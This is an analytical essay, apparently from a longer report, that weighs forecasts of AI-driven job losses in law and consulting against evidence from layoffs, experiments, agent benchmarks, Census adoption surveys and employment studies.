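The evidence is better for support staff. In July 2026 K&L Gates announced that it would cut about 10% of its business services staff, following similar moves at Clifford Chance, Baker McKenzie and BCLP (Winter, 2026, *K&L Gates to axe 10% of support staff*). Clifford Chance and Baker McKenzie had named AI among several reasons for their cuts. K&L Gates' statement mentioned a review of its structure and future growth, but not AI. The industry as a whole was hiring at the time, so a fall in demand for legal work is an unlikely cause. The firms were also cutting the workers that forecasters expected to go first. UPCEA and Lightcast's *Jobs of the Future and the Present* (2024) had predicted short-term reductions among paralegals, aides and legal assistants.

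However, the cuts cover much more than legal work. Business services includes marketing, finance, human resources and IT, and firms have been moving those jobs to cheaper cities for years. The savings may come from relocation or from undoing earlier hiring. AI has plausibly contributed to some of the losses, but the losses are too small to stop the industry growing, and the firms have not published enough to separate the causes.

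The largest recent layoff in law had nothing to do with AI. Weil, Gotshal & Manges is closing after a run of partner departures and failed merger talks, and is laying off 888 employees in New York and 107 in California, according to *Weil Gotshal gives notice of intent to lay off nearly 1K employees* (Li, 2026). Hundreds of its lawyers have already joined other firms. The layoffs are due by February 2027, and anyone counting law firm job cuts next year will include them unless they check the reasons.

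AI also creates some legal work. *The rise of the legal engineer* (Krajelis, 2026) describes lawyers moving into a new kind of job as AI changes the industry. Nobody has yet shown that there are enough of these jobs to affect overall legal employment, and Cooley's 14 vacancies are few compared with a legal workforce of 1.2 million.

### Forecasts that are still open

In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the *Financial Times* that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of people who work at a computer, including lawyers, within 12 to 18 months, which means between February and August 2027. Because the forecast is about tasks, changes in legal employment alone would not show whether it was right.

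Whether the forecast comes true depends on what "fully automated" means. If it means that AI can produce most legal documents to a professional standard, the forecast could come close. The trials found large gains with models that are now old, and Harvey's all-or-nothing scores can rise quickly once a model is nearly right on every criterion. If it means that firms no longer need a lawyer to check the work, the forecast will almost certainly fail, because the rules on licensing and liability would have to change within months.

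Deloitte's guide predicted that AI would match a paralegal by June 2024 and an average lawyer by June 2028. The paralegal prediction looks half right. In a Vals AI study published in February 2025, AI tools beat lawyers at analysing documents and extracting data, and worked at least six times faster. The lawyers did better at marking up contracts and searching company filings, according to LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025). Paralegal employment still grew in 2024. The lawyer prediction is also about ability, and its date is another eighteen months away.

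## Consulting: the predictions and what happened

Management consultants advise companies and governments on strategy, costs and organisation. Like large law firms, the big consultancies charge mainly for their staff's time and give much of the research and analysis to recent graduates. But consultants don't need a licence, and no court requires a qualified person to sign their reports, so if AI could do their work, they would lack the legal protection that helps lawyers keep their jobs.

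### Who predicted what

The early claims were more about career progression than job losses. In December, Fortune (2023) reported on hopes that AI would take over juniors' tedious early work and shorten the path to partner by years. That path takes an average of 17 years at the Big Four accounting and consulting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC).

By 2025 the claims were about AI replacing consultants. Warr (2025) collected several in *Vibe Consulting*, a talk to the British computing society BCS. In February Sam Altman described OpenAI's Deep Research tool as handling 5% of all economic tasks, including analysis that highly paid consultants used to do. In May Alan Paton, a former PwC partner who now runs the technology firm Qodea, said that over the next three to five years automation "could eliminate up to 50% of jobs" in auditing, tax and advisory work. In June *The Economist* asked who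 needed Accenture in the age of AI. Dario Amodei also named consulting, among other professions, in his May warning, as Axios reported.

Altman's 5% figure makes sense only as a claim about exposure, because OpenAI had launched Deep Research that same month and the tool can't already have been doing 5% of the world's work.

Amodei's warning also includes a number and a date, but it covers all entry-level white-collar work. Only Paton's forecast includes both for these firms, and "could" and "up to" make it as hard to disprove as Amodei's. The period Paton's forecast covers ends between May 2028 and May 2030. If the losses came at an even pace, between 15% and 25% of these jobs would be gone by November 2026.

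McKinsey's own executives were less definite. "Do we need armies of business analysts creating PowerPoints? No," Kate Smaje, the firm's head of technology and AI, said in June 2025, according to Fortune (2025). But she did not necessarily expect to have fewer analysts, only to give them more valuable work, according to IBTimes UK's *McKinsey Taps AI to Build PowerPoints and Draft Proposals*. Two months later, *The Wall Street Journal*'s *AI Is Coming for the Consultants. Inside McKinsey, ‘This Is Existential.’* (Cutter, 2025) described projects that once needed a leader and four consultants but might now need a leader and two or three working alongside AI agents, according to the extract in Law in Action's *McKinsey Loves its Bots and Proud of It*. That would be a quarter to a half fewer consultants per project, not counting the leader and the partner.

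### Forecasters with something to sell

Consultancies also publish forecasts about AI and jobs, and they sell advice to companies worried about those forecasts. Advising on AI brought in 40% of McKinsey's revenue by mid-2025, according to *McKinsey sees AI as an existential threat and opportunity* (Griffin, 2025).

In *Workforce in motion*, from McKinsey's research arm, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million American workers may have to leave declining occupations over the next decade, with a range of 6 million to 16 million. The central estimate is about 6% of American jobs, which is mild next to Amodei's warning. They also expect the economy to be able to create more jobs than automation replaces, if workers get enough retraining. McKinsey has a commercial interest in predicting a large but manageable upheaval, because it advises clients on managing such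 changes, but this probably affects the emphasis more than the arithmetic.

McKinsey has also published results unfavourable to AI, though it could also win business from companies that have bought AI and got nothing from it. In its survey from the summer of 2025, which Warr summarises, only 39% of respondents saw any effect on their organisation's profits, and nearly two-thirds said their organisation had not begun to scale AI up. For the coming year, 32% expected their workforce to shrink, 43% expected no change and 13% expected growth.

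Critics of the big firms have interests too. Paton runs a smaller technology company, which stands to gain if clients lose faith in the Big Four.

### The Boston Consulting Group experiment

The best evidence on how AI affects consultants' work comes from a 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland et al., 2026). The researchers gave realistic tasks to 758 of the firm's consultants, about 7% of those below management level. The study circulated as a working paper from September 2023 and appeared in a journal in March 2026 (Harvard Business School, 2026).

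Everyone first did a task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and brief training in writing prompts. About half of the participants worked on launching a new shoe, through 18 linked tasks such as proposing ideas, dividing up the market and writing a press release. Pretests had shown that GPT-4 did this kind of work well. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster, and human graders scored their answers about 32% higher. The working paper and One Useful Thing, a newsletter by one of the researchers, gave the quality gain as 40%. Weaker consultants gained most, as in the call-centre study, but here the stronger half also gained a good deal.

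The other half of the participants had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed this task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without guidance. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interview notes contained details that changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose correctly. With GPT-4 alone 70.6% did, and with the training only 60% did. The average fall is 19 percentage points, so AI more than doubled the error rate, from about 15% to 35%. (The abstract has "19% less likely", but the relative fall is about 23%.)

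Consultants who had AI also finished the brand task 18% to 30% sooner. Graders who didn't know the right answer found these consultants' recommendations more coherent and persuasive, even when they were wrong. A partner who reviews a junior's work by checking whether the argument is coherent would be more likely to miss these mistakes.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose one set of tasks because AI did them well and one task because it did not, so their experiment measures AI's effect on each kind of task but not how much of a consultant's week each kind takes up. If half of the work were like the shoe project, and consultants used AI for all of that half, each project would need about 12.5% less labour in the employment formula. The result for the brand task comes from a single problem and a model from the spring of 2023.

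### What agents can do now

AI agents, which work through many steps with files and software, have improved very quickly on consulting tasks. For *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), teams of former consultants, bankers and lawyers acted out client projects for five to ten days. Each project produced emails, spreadsheets and documents, about 166 files on average. The experts then wrote tasks that required finding the right information in those files, and estimated that each consulting task would take a professional 1.7 hours. In January 2026 the best agent met every requirement on 22.7% of the consulting tasks at its first attempt.

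By September the best agent, running on Claude Opus 5.5, scored 80.0%, according to Mercor's *Best AI models for management consulting agents*. Mercor, the company behind the test, hires professionals to train and evaluate AI. The two scores are not strictly comparable. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes a revision that cut the consulting tasks from 160 to 80 and removed ambiguities, which raised scores overall. The revision also gave no credit to agents that offered several answers in case one was right. An older model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, got only 19.7% on the consulting tasks, so better models probably account for most of the rise. Across consulting, banking and law, Mercor's *APEX newsletter* now puts Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%, nine points above Opus 5.5.

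These agents still need supervision. When Bennett and colleagues ran each task four times, the most consistent model was right all four times on only 56.3% of them. Warr recounts how Deloitte had to give the Australian government a refund for a report with unchecked errors. The client found 20, including invented quotations and references.

The test covers analysis better than the rest of the job. Only 11 of the original 160 consulting tasks required a file such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet, and the others required a short message. One sample task requires three figures from a chart and a table of customers, and an agent fails if it answers 4.8 instead of rounding down to 4. Epoch AI notes that professionals created the tasks from scratch, so they aren't records of paid client work. Vidgen and colleagues also surveyed 227 consultants, lawyers and financial analysts, who spent only 47%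 of their time on core activities. Meetings, messages, administration and learning took up much of the rest. An AI that did all the core work might therefore leave about half the week untouched, although some meetings exist only to coordinate the people doing that work.

The gap may not last. Bloomberg's *Ex-McKinsey Consultants Are Training AI Models to Replace Them* (2025) reports that nearly 150 former consultants from McKinsey, Bain, BCG and other firms had signed up to teach AI models the industry's entry-level tasks.

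### Headcount and graduate hiring

**McKinsey** has had the largest reported fall in headcount. Griffin reported that its workforce shrank 11%, from 45,000 to 40,000, in the 18 months to August 2025, while it deployed some 12,000 AI agents. A better explanation than AI is that consultancies hired heavily in the boom after the pandemic and then faced weak demand, which Bloomberg describes in markets from Britain and China to Saudi Arabia and Australia. McKinsey's fall began around the start of 2024, when its in-house AI tool, Lilli, was only months old. Accenture and BCG had access to much the same technology, yet each employed more people in 2024 than in 2022. Moving jobs to cheaper countries would not explain McKinsey's fall, because the figures are worldwide.

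McKinsey's own plans also changed. In November, Bloomberg (2025) reported that McKinsey and Bain intended to increase hiring. More recent evidence is thin. *AI重塑咨询* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经), mentions job cuts at McKinsey. In December 2026 the firm sent 35,000 employees a personal summary of their AI use, according to IT之家's *麦肯锡为员工推出“2026年度AI报告”，为3.5万名员工总结AI使用情况* (2026). If that was everyone, McKinsey has lost another eighth of its staff since 2025, but the firm may not have shrunk at all if the summaries left out people who seldom use AI.

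**PwC** offers better evidence that AI reduces junior hiring, though more in the United States than in Britain. *PwC Aims To Cut 200 Entry-Level Jobs Amid AI Development* (Mousicos, 2025) links a fall of 200 in the British intake to AI. But according to Fortune (2025), the firm's UK head, Marco Amitrano, mainly blamed weak productivity and wrote that investment and deal-making were still far below their level just after the pandemic. Fortune also reported that internal documents showed plans to cut US entry-level hiring by almost a third over three years. *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American firm is hiring fewer junior consultants and accountants but more data scientists. Weak demand alone would not cause that change in the mix. Offshoring could explain part of it, since moving routine analysis abroad also reduces the need for American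 juniors, and nobody outside PwC can separate the effects of offshoring and AI.

Harris-Davison (2026), in *PwC chief*, reports that PwC's UK chief now expects junior hiring across the sector to "push back up". If hiring recovers while AI keeps improving, that would suggest the economy caused most of the fall in Britain. The prediction has no number or date, but the 2027 graduate intake will be a fair test.

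**KPMG** put close to 600 British jobs at risk in early 2026 and announced another 200 cuts in September. The Irish Times' *KPMG UK to cut another 200 jobs, including roles working on AI* (2026) reports that managers told staff the firm needed to "right-size" capacity in the affected businesses. Cutting people who work on AI fits weak client demand, or overhiring for an expected AI boom, better than displacement. The two rounds total about 800 jobs at a firm with well over 10,000 people in Britain, far below the pace Paton's upper figure implies.

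Consulting firms also cut jobs because they lost government work, mainly in the United States, where the Trump administration reviewed federal consulting contracts in 2025 and cancelled many of them. These cancellations can't explain cuts in Britain, but they affect any American total, because headcounts don't separate jobs lost to cancelled contracts from jobs lost to automation.

Investors are more pessimistic about consulting than one would expect from the employment figures. *Consulting Firms Face AI Threat as Shares Slide Up to 57%* (Holloway, 2026) reports that Accenture lost more than 57% of its market value in the year to June 2026 and Capgemini nearly 40%, although the biggest firms' revenue kept growing. Share prices reflect expected profits, which can fall without job losses if clients refuse to pay the old fees. Fortune reported that Capgemini's strategy chief said in March that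 AI was not killing off consultants, but a consulting executive would be unlikely to say otherwise.

### Management analysts

Official US figures show no collapse in consulting employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calls consultants "management analysts", and its *Management Analysts* counts 1,077,100 of them in 2025 and projects 1,186,300 by 2035. Two earlier rounds of projections, which Career Girls' *Management Analyst* and ACFE's *Management Analysts* reproduce, gave similar growth.

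| Projection period | Management analysts | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–33 | +11% | +4.0% |
| 2024–34 | +9% | +3.1% |
| 2025–35 | +10% | +3.5% |

Recent growth has been weaker than projected. The 2024–34 projections put employment at 1,169,700 after 9% growth, which implies about 1,073,000 jobs at the start. The occupation therefore grew by well under 1% in the following year, and may not have grown at all.

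Management analysts are also a much broader group than the consultants in the forecasts. Only a third work in professional services firms, while 18% work in government and 14% are self-employed. Even a large fall in graduate hiring at a dozen famous firms would barely show in the total.

The projected growth is also small compared with turnover. BLS expects about 94,100 openings a year, but only about 10,900 come from growth. The other 83,200 come from people changing occupation or leaving work. If employers left about one in eight of those vacancies unfilled because AI let the remaining staff cover the work, the growth would disappear even with no layoffs.

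### How AI creates consulting work

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects AI to add to demand for consultants. It projects that professional, scientific and technical services will add 926,700 jobs by 2035, and names AI systems, research and the associated consulting as reasons. Companies that buy AI have to choose uses for it, clean up their data, reorganise work and train people, and many pay outsiders to help. According to Warr, EY reported that its AI-related revenue grew 30% in its 2025 financial year and that more than 15,000 of its people had worked on AI-led projects.

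It is hard to tell how much of this work is additional. No big firm reports AI revenue separately, and a project that used to count as "digital transformation" can count as AI today. McKinsey's revenue was last reported at just over $16 billion, for 2023. If the total has stayed near that level, the 40% from AI advice, about $6.4 billion, has mostly replaced other work or relabelled it. Some of the demand may also be temporary, because clients need less help once their systems are running.

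Clients can also ask the AI directly. Warr gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same problem, a British retailer with falling online sales. All three produced a sensible 90-day plan that began with the same analysis of website data. This helps small firms that could never afford a consultant, without taking work from consultants. But a large firm that would have paid for the plan might now hire consultants only to carry it out.

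### Fewer juniors

Consultancies have traditionally been pyramids, with a few partners above many juniors whose work earns much of the partners' profit. Suppose a client pays $3,000 a day for each junior, who costs the firm $1,000. A project with four juniors makes the firm a profit of $8,000 a day. If AI lets two juniors do the same work, that profit falls to $4,000 if the firm still charges by the day, but rises to $10,000 if it charges a fixed fee equal to the old price, ignoring the cost of the AI. Firms therefore have a strong reason to stop charging for time, and so do clients to ask for the savings. The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026) reports that companies are pressing Accenture and the Big Four for savings.

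*AI transforms major consulting firms from Pyramids to Obelisks says McKinsey* (Griffin, 2025) reports that the *Harvard Business Review* calls consulting firms' new shape an "obelisk", which is narrower at the bottom. Others predict a diamond, with most people in the middle. Bloomberg also quotes the opposite view, that firms still need juniors to deal with clients and help them change how they work. Yicai reports that leading firms have frozen starting pay for graduates and that Deloitte has changed its grades. The pay freeze could reflect lower demand for juniors or an ordinary downturn. *How AI is forcing the Big Four to rethink graduate training* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) reports that the Big Four are also restructuring their graduate training.

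Hiring fewer graduates also affects promotion. If a firm hires 100 graduates a year and 10 eventually become partners, then after halving its intake it must promote twice the share of its recruits to partner, hire experienced people from elsewhere, or have fewer partners. The juniors who are hired might then rise faster, as the 2023 forecast predicted, while many others never get the chance. That forecast can't be checked for a long time, because at the average pace of 17 years, someone who joined a Big Four firm in 2023 would become a partner in 2040.

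## How firms adopted AI and what it did to their headcount

Klarna, Salesforce and the big consultancies attract attention partly because they talk so much about AI, so they are a poor guide to how ordinary firms have used it. The broadest evidence on ordinary firms comes from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which has asked American employers about AI since September 2023, usually every two weeks.

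### How many firms use AI

In the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0% of US businesses with employees used AI in some part of the business, up from 17.3% a year earlier, according to the Census figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Only about one business in ten answers the survey, but it still drew about 117,000 responses last winter, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). A sample that large leaves little random error, but firms that answer may differ from those that don't.

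Comparing the rates over time is harder because Census has changed the question twice. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services", so a plumbing firm that wrote its advertisements with ChatGPT could truthfully answer no. Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment* that the share answering yes to that wording rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% two years later. Census then asked about "any of its business functions", and the share jumped to about 18%, so the new wording added at least as much as two years of growth had.

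Willison (2026) describes the other change in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. In October 2026, after an executive order, Census began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The share fell from 24.6% to 24.2% and then rose to 25.0%, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many people. It is safest to measure growth over the eleven months between the two changes, when the share rose from 17.3% to 24.6%.

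Firms have become good at predicting their own AI adoption. TechInformed reports on a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared how many firms expected to use AI within six months with how many did. In the third quarter of 2023, firms' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to use it, and just over 21% did. More recently, firms have slightly underestimated their use. The US Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 20% and 23% of firms asked between December and May expected to be using AI within six months, and that the actual share had passed 24% by October.

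Other sources give much higher rates. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three surveys from late 2025, and *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census rate with two commercial sources.

| What the source counts | Period | Share | Named in |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI in any function | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 18% | Bonney and colleagues |
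| The same, weighted by employment | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 32% | Bonney and colleagues |
| US workers using generative AI for work | Nov 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| US workers at firms using large language models | Nov 2025 | 54% | Allen |
| US workers at firms using any AI | Nov 2025 | 78% | Allen |
| Customers of the payments company Ramp that paid for AI | Sept 2026 | 55.9% | Benaich |
| Respondents to McKinsey's worldwide survey whose organisation regularly uses AI | May–June 2026 | nearly 90% | Benaich |

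AI adoption rates depend on whether surveys count firms, workers who use AI, or workers whose employers use it, even if every response is accurate. Suppose an economy has nine firms with 10 employees each and one firm with 210. Only the large firm uses AI, and half its staff use it. Then 10% of firms use AI, 35% of workers use it, and 70% of workers are at a firm that uses it. US employment is also concentrated in large firms. Fewer than 1% of US firms have 250 or more employees, but they employ 56% of workers, according to Allen. About 41% of these large firms used AI this autumn, compared with 23% of firms with one to four employees, according to Willison's chart of the Census data.

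Allen considers this the main reason the surveys disagree, but it can't explain everything. When Bonney and colleagues weighted the Census answers by employment, the rate rose from 18% to 32%, which closes less than a quarter of the gap to the 78% in the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey. The rest probably comes from who answers and what they think counts. The Atlanta Fed asks senior executives, who may feel that they ought to be using AI. The person who fills in the Census form may know less, and about one in ten respondents answers "do not know".

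The Census rate also looks too low compared with what workers report. If 41% of workers use generative AI at work, at least 41% must work at firms where somebody uses it, but the weighted Census rate is only 32%. Some staff use it without their employer's knowledge, and some respondents may not think an occasional email draft is worth mentioning.

The Ramp and McKinsey figures come from unrepresentative samples. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) summarises the Ramp figure as more than half of all businesses, but it covers only firms that pay their bills through Ramp, which probably include a larger share of technology companies than the economy as a whole. Payment data also leave out free tools and include subscriptions that nobody uses. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

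These rates don't fit the employment formula directly, but they can be roughly converted. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) report in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* that the median American who uses generative AI at work does so for five hours a week. If 41% of workers use it for 5 hours out of 40, people do about 5% of all work with AI. Goldman estimated that a quarter of US work was exposed, so people would be doing about 20% of the exposed work with AI. If AI saves 30% of the time on that work, each unit of output needs about 1.5% less labour. This estimate is probably low, because a few people use AI all day and raise the average well above the median. But it is much closer to the headcount changes firms report than a forecast starting from the 78% rate would be.

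### What firms say about their own headcount

The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses whether AI changed their total employment in the previous six months. Tabarrok reports that last winter 2.3% said AI had increased it, 2.0% said AI had decreased it, and 95.7% reported no change. Two years earlier the figures were 2.8%, 2.6% and 94.6%. These must be shares of firms that use AI, because 5.4% reported a change in the earlier survey, when only about 5% of all firms used AI. Last winter 18% of firms used AI, so about 0.4% of all firms had cut jobs because of it.

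Weighting the answers by employment gives nearly the same result, so large firms do not show a different pattern. But Census asked only about the direction of the change in headcount, so a firm that cut one job counts the same as a firm of equal size that cut half its staff.

Bonney and colleagues found that firms that had put AI into more of their business functions, or had invested in changing their operations for it, were more likely to have falling employment. After accounting for this, they found no such association for individual employees' use of AI for tasks such as writing. These are correlations, and a firm that already plans to shrink may be more willing to invest in automation.

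Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. Although 69% of the firms used AI, more than 90% of the executives said that it had not affected employment at their firms over the previous three years, and 89% reported no effect on productivity.

The executives expected larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries by 2028. That is about one job in 140, far below the losses in public warnings, and most firms could make the cut through normal annual turnover, without layoffs.

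The executives' forecast covers only firms that exist now, so it leaves out jobs lost at firms that AI drives out of business and jobs at companies not yet founded. Executives in accommodation, food services, wholesale and retail expected larger cuts than those in other industries. Yet *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026), a study of job advertisements, found that accommodation, food services and retail were among the industries least exposed to generative AI. Perhaps these executives were thinking of other technology, such as software that forecasts demand, since the survey covered all kinds of AI.

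American employees answered the same questions and expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. Neither they nor the executives expected employment to collapse. The executives' forecast is probably better because they decide how many people to hire, but they also hear more sales pitches from AI companies.

### Matching adoption to employment records

When firms and executives report how AI changed their headcount, they have to judge what would have happened without it. Researchers can avoid relying on that judgment by comparing firms or workers that adopted AI with similar ones that did not, before and after ChatGPT's release. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of shocks that hit both groups equally, such as higher interest rates.

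Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) have the best data on this, in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. They worked with Statistics Denmark to survey workers in 11 exposed occupations, including customer support, law and software development. The latest round, in late 2024, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. They matched every respondent to monthly government records of earnings and hours, so the results don't rely on workers remembering their pay.

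Humlum and Vestergaard found that, two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbots had had almost no effect on earnings or hours in the 11 Danish occupations they studied. Their estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2%. The effect was also close to zero for people who used chatbots every day and for people who reported large productivity gains, and it was not significant in any occupation. Workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots did not differ from the others in total employment, in the jobs they created or cut, or in the kinds of people they hired. Danish firms can hire and fire about as easily as American ones, so strict employment law does not explain these results.

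Early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI also fell in Denmark, as it did in American payroll records. But firms that had adopted chatbots did not drive the fall. This weakens the case that AI caused it, because a firm can hardly replace juniors with software it doesn't use. It might still stop hiring them because it expects AI to do their work soon.

In workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of staff had used one at work anyway, compared with 93% in workplaces that encouraged use, provided a company chatbot and trained people. The study therefore compares more use with less use, which would tend to make any effect look smaller. The records also stop in December 2024, before AI agents that can work through long tasks came into wide use.

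Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI, compared with other firms, while senior employment did not. In a version revised in May 2026, they used online CVs to track 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for somebody to integrate generative AI into its work. An earlier version, which some researchers cite as Lichtinger and Maasoum (2025), put the fall in junior employment at 7.7%, or 12% after also allowing for the trend among senior staff at the same firms. Most of the fall came from a 22% drop in junior hiring, with little change in departures.

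The timing makes this result hard to attribute to AI. The fall began in the first quarter of 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, when hardly any firm could have bought the software, built it into its work and revised its hiring plans. Firms that advertise for AI specialists are also likely to be technology companies, many of which had overhired in 2021 and were cutting back. Comparing juniors with seniors removes the effect of a shock that affects a whole firm equally, but a hiring freeze affects juniors more. Some of the 22% may still be due to AI, especially in later years.

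Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*. They matched the AI spending of 21,559 US firms on Ramp with staff records that Revelio Labs builds from online profiles, and counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 on AI in each of three consecutive months. Over the two years after adoption, headcount at the third of adopters with the highest early AI spending per employee was about 10% higher than at comparable firms that had not yet adopted, and entry-level headcount was 12% higher. The other two-thirds had no detectable change.

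It is unclear whether adopting AI caused the headcount gains. The adopters were larger, more technical and already growing faster, and a company that is about to expand buys more of everything, including AI. Comparing them with later adopters reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The gains were also concentrated in the information sector, which includes software companies that profit from the AI boom. Two of the three researchers work for Ramp and the third works for Revelio Labs. Kharazian and colleagues say their results "counter predictions that AI adoption will lead to broad job loss", but results from such a select group of firms are weak evidence about the rest of the economy.

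The two American studies both follow people through online profiles, but their estimates for juniors differ by about 20 percentage points, most likely because they compare different groups of firms. One identifies AI adopters by their hiring advertisements, which selects companies that are rebuilding their work around AI, while the other uses payments for AI, which selects companies with money to spend. The Danish study has a weaker contrast between adopters and non-adopters, but it has much better employment records and includes a survey of what people used. Its estimate of an average effect close to zero is the most believable of the three for the period up to the end of 2024.

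### Why widespread use has cost few jobs

Part of the answer is that the time savings are small. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put them at about 3% on average in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, the first version of the Danish study. At that rate, an office with 30 people in an exposed occupation would save slightly less than one person's work, and because the savings would be spread across all 30, it would be hard to cut a job. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, so many of them could not cut even one job with savings of that size.

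In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some of those tasks exist only because of AI, such as checking its output, drafting rules for its use and building it into existing systems. At workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks, compared with 8% elsewhere. Some workers who had never used a chatbot had also taken on new tasks.

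Employers are changing jobs as well as cutting them. Wang and colleagues classified the tasks in 9.4 million American job advertisements from 2021 to mid-2025 and found that the average exposure of advertised work to AI had fallen. From the third quarter of 2023, changes in the kinds of jobs firms advertised explained 52% of the fall. New tasks within the same kinds of jobs, which a count of posts would not show, explained 39.5%. But average exposure peaked in early 2022, so part of the fall probably had causes other than AI, such as the slump in technology hiring.

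Reorganising a firm takes time and money before it produces savings. Tabarrok notes that 64% of the firms using the technology in the Census survey had changed nothing about the business to use AI. Fifteen per cent had trained existing staff, 15% had built new workflows, and just over 1% had hired people with AI skills. Research on earlier technologies found a "productivity J-curve", in which firms first pay for training and new procedures and measure the benefit only later. Humlum and Vestergaard think generative AI is at the bottom of such a curve.

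Some losses don't appear in firms' headcounts because the workers are freelancers or employees of outside suppliers. Kharazian and colleagues describe earlier work by their co-author Ryan Stevens on firms that had spent heavily on online freelancers. After ChatGPT's release, those firms cut that spending and bought more AI. Each dollar cut from freelancer spending was associated with about three cents more spent on AI, so either AI is far cheaper than freelancers or most of the cut had other causes. Klarna's 700 agents also worked for outside suppliers.

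These explanations imply different futures. If firms are slow to reorganise, the job losses are still to come, and the firms that have gone furthest should lose jobs first. That fits the association Bonney and colleagues found. It also fits Tabarrok's report that, among firms where AI does something an employee used to do, 7.1% now say it has taken over a large number of tasks, up from 2.4% two years earlier, and 22% say a moderate number, up from 13%. Only about 10% of AI users say it has replaced any of an employee's work, so firms where it has taken over a moderate or large number of tasks are about 0.5% of all firms.

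If people keep finding other useful work for the hours saved, those losses may never come. The share of AI-using firms that reported job cuts fell slightly over the same two years, from 2.6% to 2.0%, while the technology improved greatly. That is only weak evidence against delayed losses, because millions of light users joined the group and diluted it. A better test would follow the firms that used AI most in 2024 and check whether their employment later fell behind other firms'.

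### Layoffs attributed to AI

The count of job cuts that journalists quote most often comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help laid-off staff find new work. Each month the firm adds up the cuts that US employers have announced, using company statements, news reports and the layoff notices that employers file with state governments. It sorts the cuts by the reason the employer gave, and has included AI as a reason since May 2023. The count covers planned cuts, so it can include some that a company later scales back.

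Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The starting month suggests that the bank used Challenger's data. The total is about 0.1% of the labour force and averages about 5,000 layoffs a month. American employers lay off or discharge roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so companies cited AI for about 0.3% of layoffs over the period.

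Employers have several reasons to blame AI for cuts that it did not cause. Hartley and colleagues list Amazon, Microsoft, Intel, Verizon, HP, IBM and Block among the companies that have cited AI for large layoffs since 2025. Some of these companies sell AI, so they have the same reason as Salesforce to exaggerate its effect. A company may also cite AI when it cuts staff to pay for data centres, even though no software took over their work.

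Companies also have reasons not to attribute job cuts to AI. Doing so can start a dispute with a union, as Commonwealth Bank of Australia found. An employer that wants its staff to embrace AI would also rather not tell them that it replaced their colleagues. "Restructuring" is a safer word. More importantly, a count of announced job cuts misses attrition, which is how Klarna says it halved its workforce.

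On net, the count could be too high or too low, and the error probably changes over time. If investors start to reward companies for talking about AI, the count will rise even if AI takes over no more work than before. A rising count is therefore weak evidence that AI is displacing more workers.

In a YouGov survey by Jeffrey Dixon in August 2026, about 3% of workers reportedly said they had lost a job to AI. Across the US labour force of about 170 million, that would be about 5 million people, some 25 times Goldman's total. Layoffs at small firms, quiet dismissals and freelancers losing clients could account for part of the difference.

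But surveys measure rare events badly. If 2 in every 100 respondents misread the question or wrongly blame AI, they make up two-thirds of a 3% result. Someone who loses a job rarely knows exactly why, and AI is an easy explanation when it is constantly in the news. Workers also can't know whether they lost out on a job that an employer decided not to advertise.

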